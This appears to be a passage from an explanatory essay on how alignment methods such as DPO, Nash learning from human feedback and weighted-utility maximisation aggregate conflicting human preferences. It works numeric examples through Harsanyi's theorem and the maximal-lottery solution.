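A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest reward because B's average win rate is 55%, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. The fit predicts that A beats B only 48% of the time. With a small enough β, DPO's ideal policy would nearly always answer B, although 65% of raters prefer A to B.

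In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes two responses and predicts how often people pick the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. When both choose it, neither can do better by switching.

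In the example, any single response loses to another, so the equilibrium has to be a mixture. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of A, B and C. Each response must win exactly half its comparisons against the mixture. For A and B this gives

0.15b − 0.10c = 0,

−0.15a + 0.25c = 0.

Since the probabilities sum to one, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. Every other policy is a mixture of A, B and C, so it also wins exactly half the time against this one. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery.

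Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects diverse preferences better than a policy that always gives one answer. But the policy has no information about which group a user belongs to. In this example, it gives people their first choice 34.5% of the time, compared with 40% for always answering A. Its advantage is instead that no majority would prefer another policy.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit. Nash learning still ignores how strongly people feel. In the 60:40 example, it always answers A without a KL penalty, as RLHF would.

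Finding the equilibrium is also harder than minimising DPO's loss, because the opponent changes during training. Munos and colleagues train the policy against a blend of itself and the initial model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simpler method, training the policy against itself, is equivalent to a version of IPO that collects new comparisons during training. It also finds that this method may be unstable and proposes a more stable one.

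### Is average utility the right standard?

So far we have treated a lower average utility as a failure. The main argument for this standard is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The indifference condition makes society's ranking depend only on people's utilities. The expected-utility axioms make society's value for a gamble the average of its values for the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and only a weighted sum of utilities meets both requirements.

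Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. They assume that each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of known features. A model's effect on everyone's welfare then depends only on what they call its impact, a list of one number per feature. The possible impacts form a convex set, and each person's welfare is a linear function of the impact, so the best model is easy to find even with added constraints.

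In the 60:40 example, let q be the probability that the model favours A. Compared with a coin flip, the majority gains 2(q − ½) and the minority gains −4(q − ½). The average gain is highest when q is 0, where the majority loses 1 and the minority gains 2. If the developer also requires that neither group lose more than 0.5, the best q is 0.25.

Acting on stated utilities gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the majority claimed that A was better by 4 instead of 2, the stated average would become 0.8 and the model would favour A. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following the preferences of one randomly chosen person removes this incentive, though it usually lowers average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can also change the result of a Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

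An older objection to averaging is that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and doubling someone's utility scale has the same effect as doubling her weight. The Bradley-Terry model measures each rater's utility relative to the noise in her own choices, which may differ between raters. The minority in the 60:40 example may care twice as much as the majority, or they may care equally and choose with half as much noise. In the second case, the true gaps are 2 and −2, and average utility favours A by 0.4. Without a correction for noise, averaging gives more weight to raters who choose more consistently, whether or not they have more at stake.

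The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem also come from preferences between gambles, while those in the Bradley-Terry model come from how often people pick each response, so the two can differ.

Shirali and colleagues offer a different argument for weighted sums. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one group's utilities should not change which response is best. Under suitable regularity conditions, only weighted sums have this property. Maximising the utility of the worst-off group does not, because adding a constant can change which group is worst off. This argument does not determine the weights either. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight and that the decision is not purely technical.

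The Borda count doesn't require comparing one person's units of utility with another's, because it depends only on how often each person picks a response over the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences, as average utility does, could be dangerous. So departing from average utility, as DPO does, is not always a mistake. DPO's dependence on which responses the developers sampled is harder to justify, because that selection is not evidence of what anyone wants.
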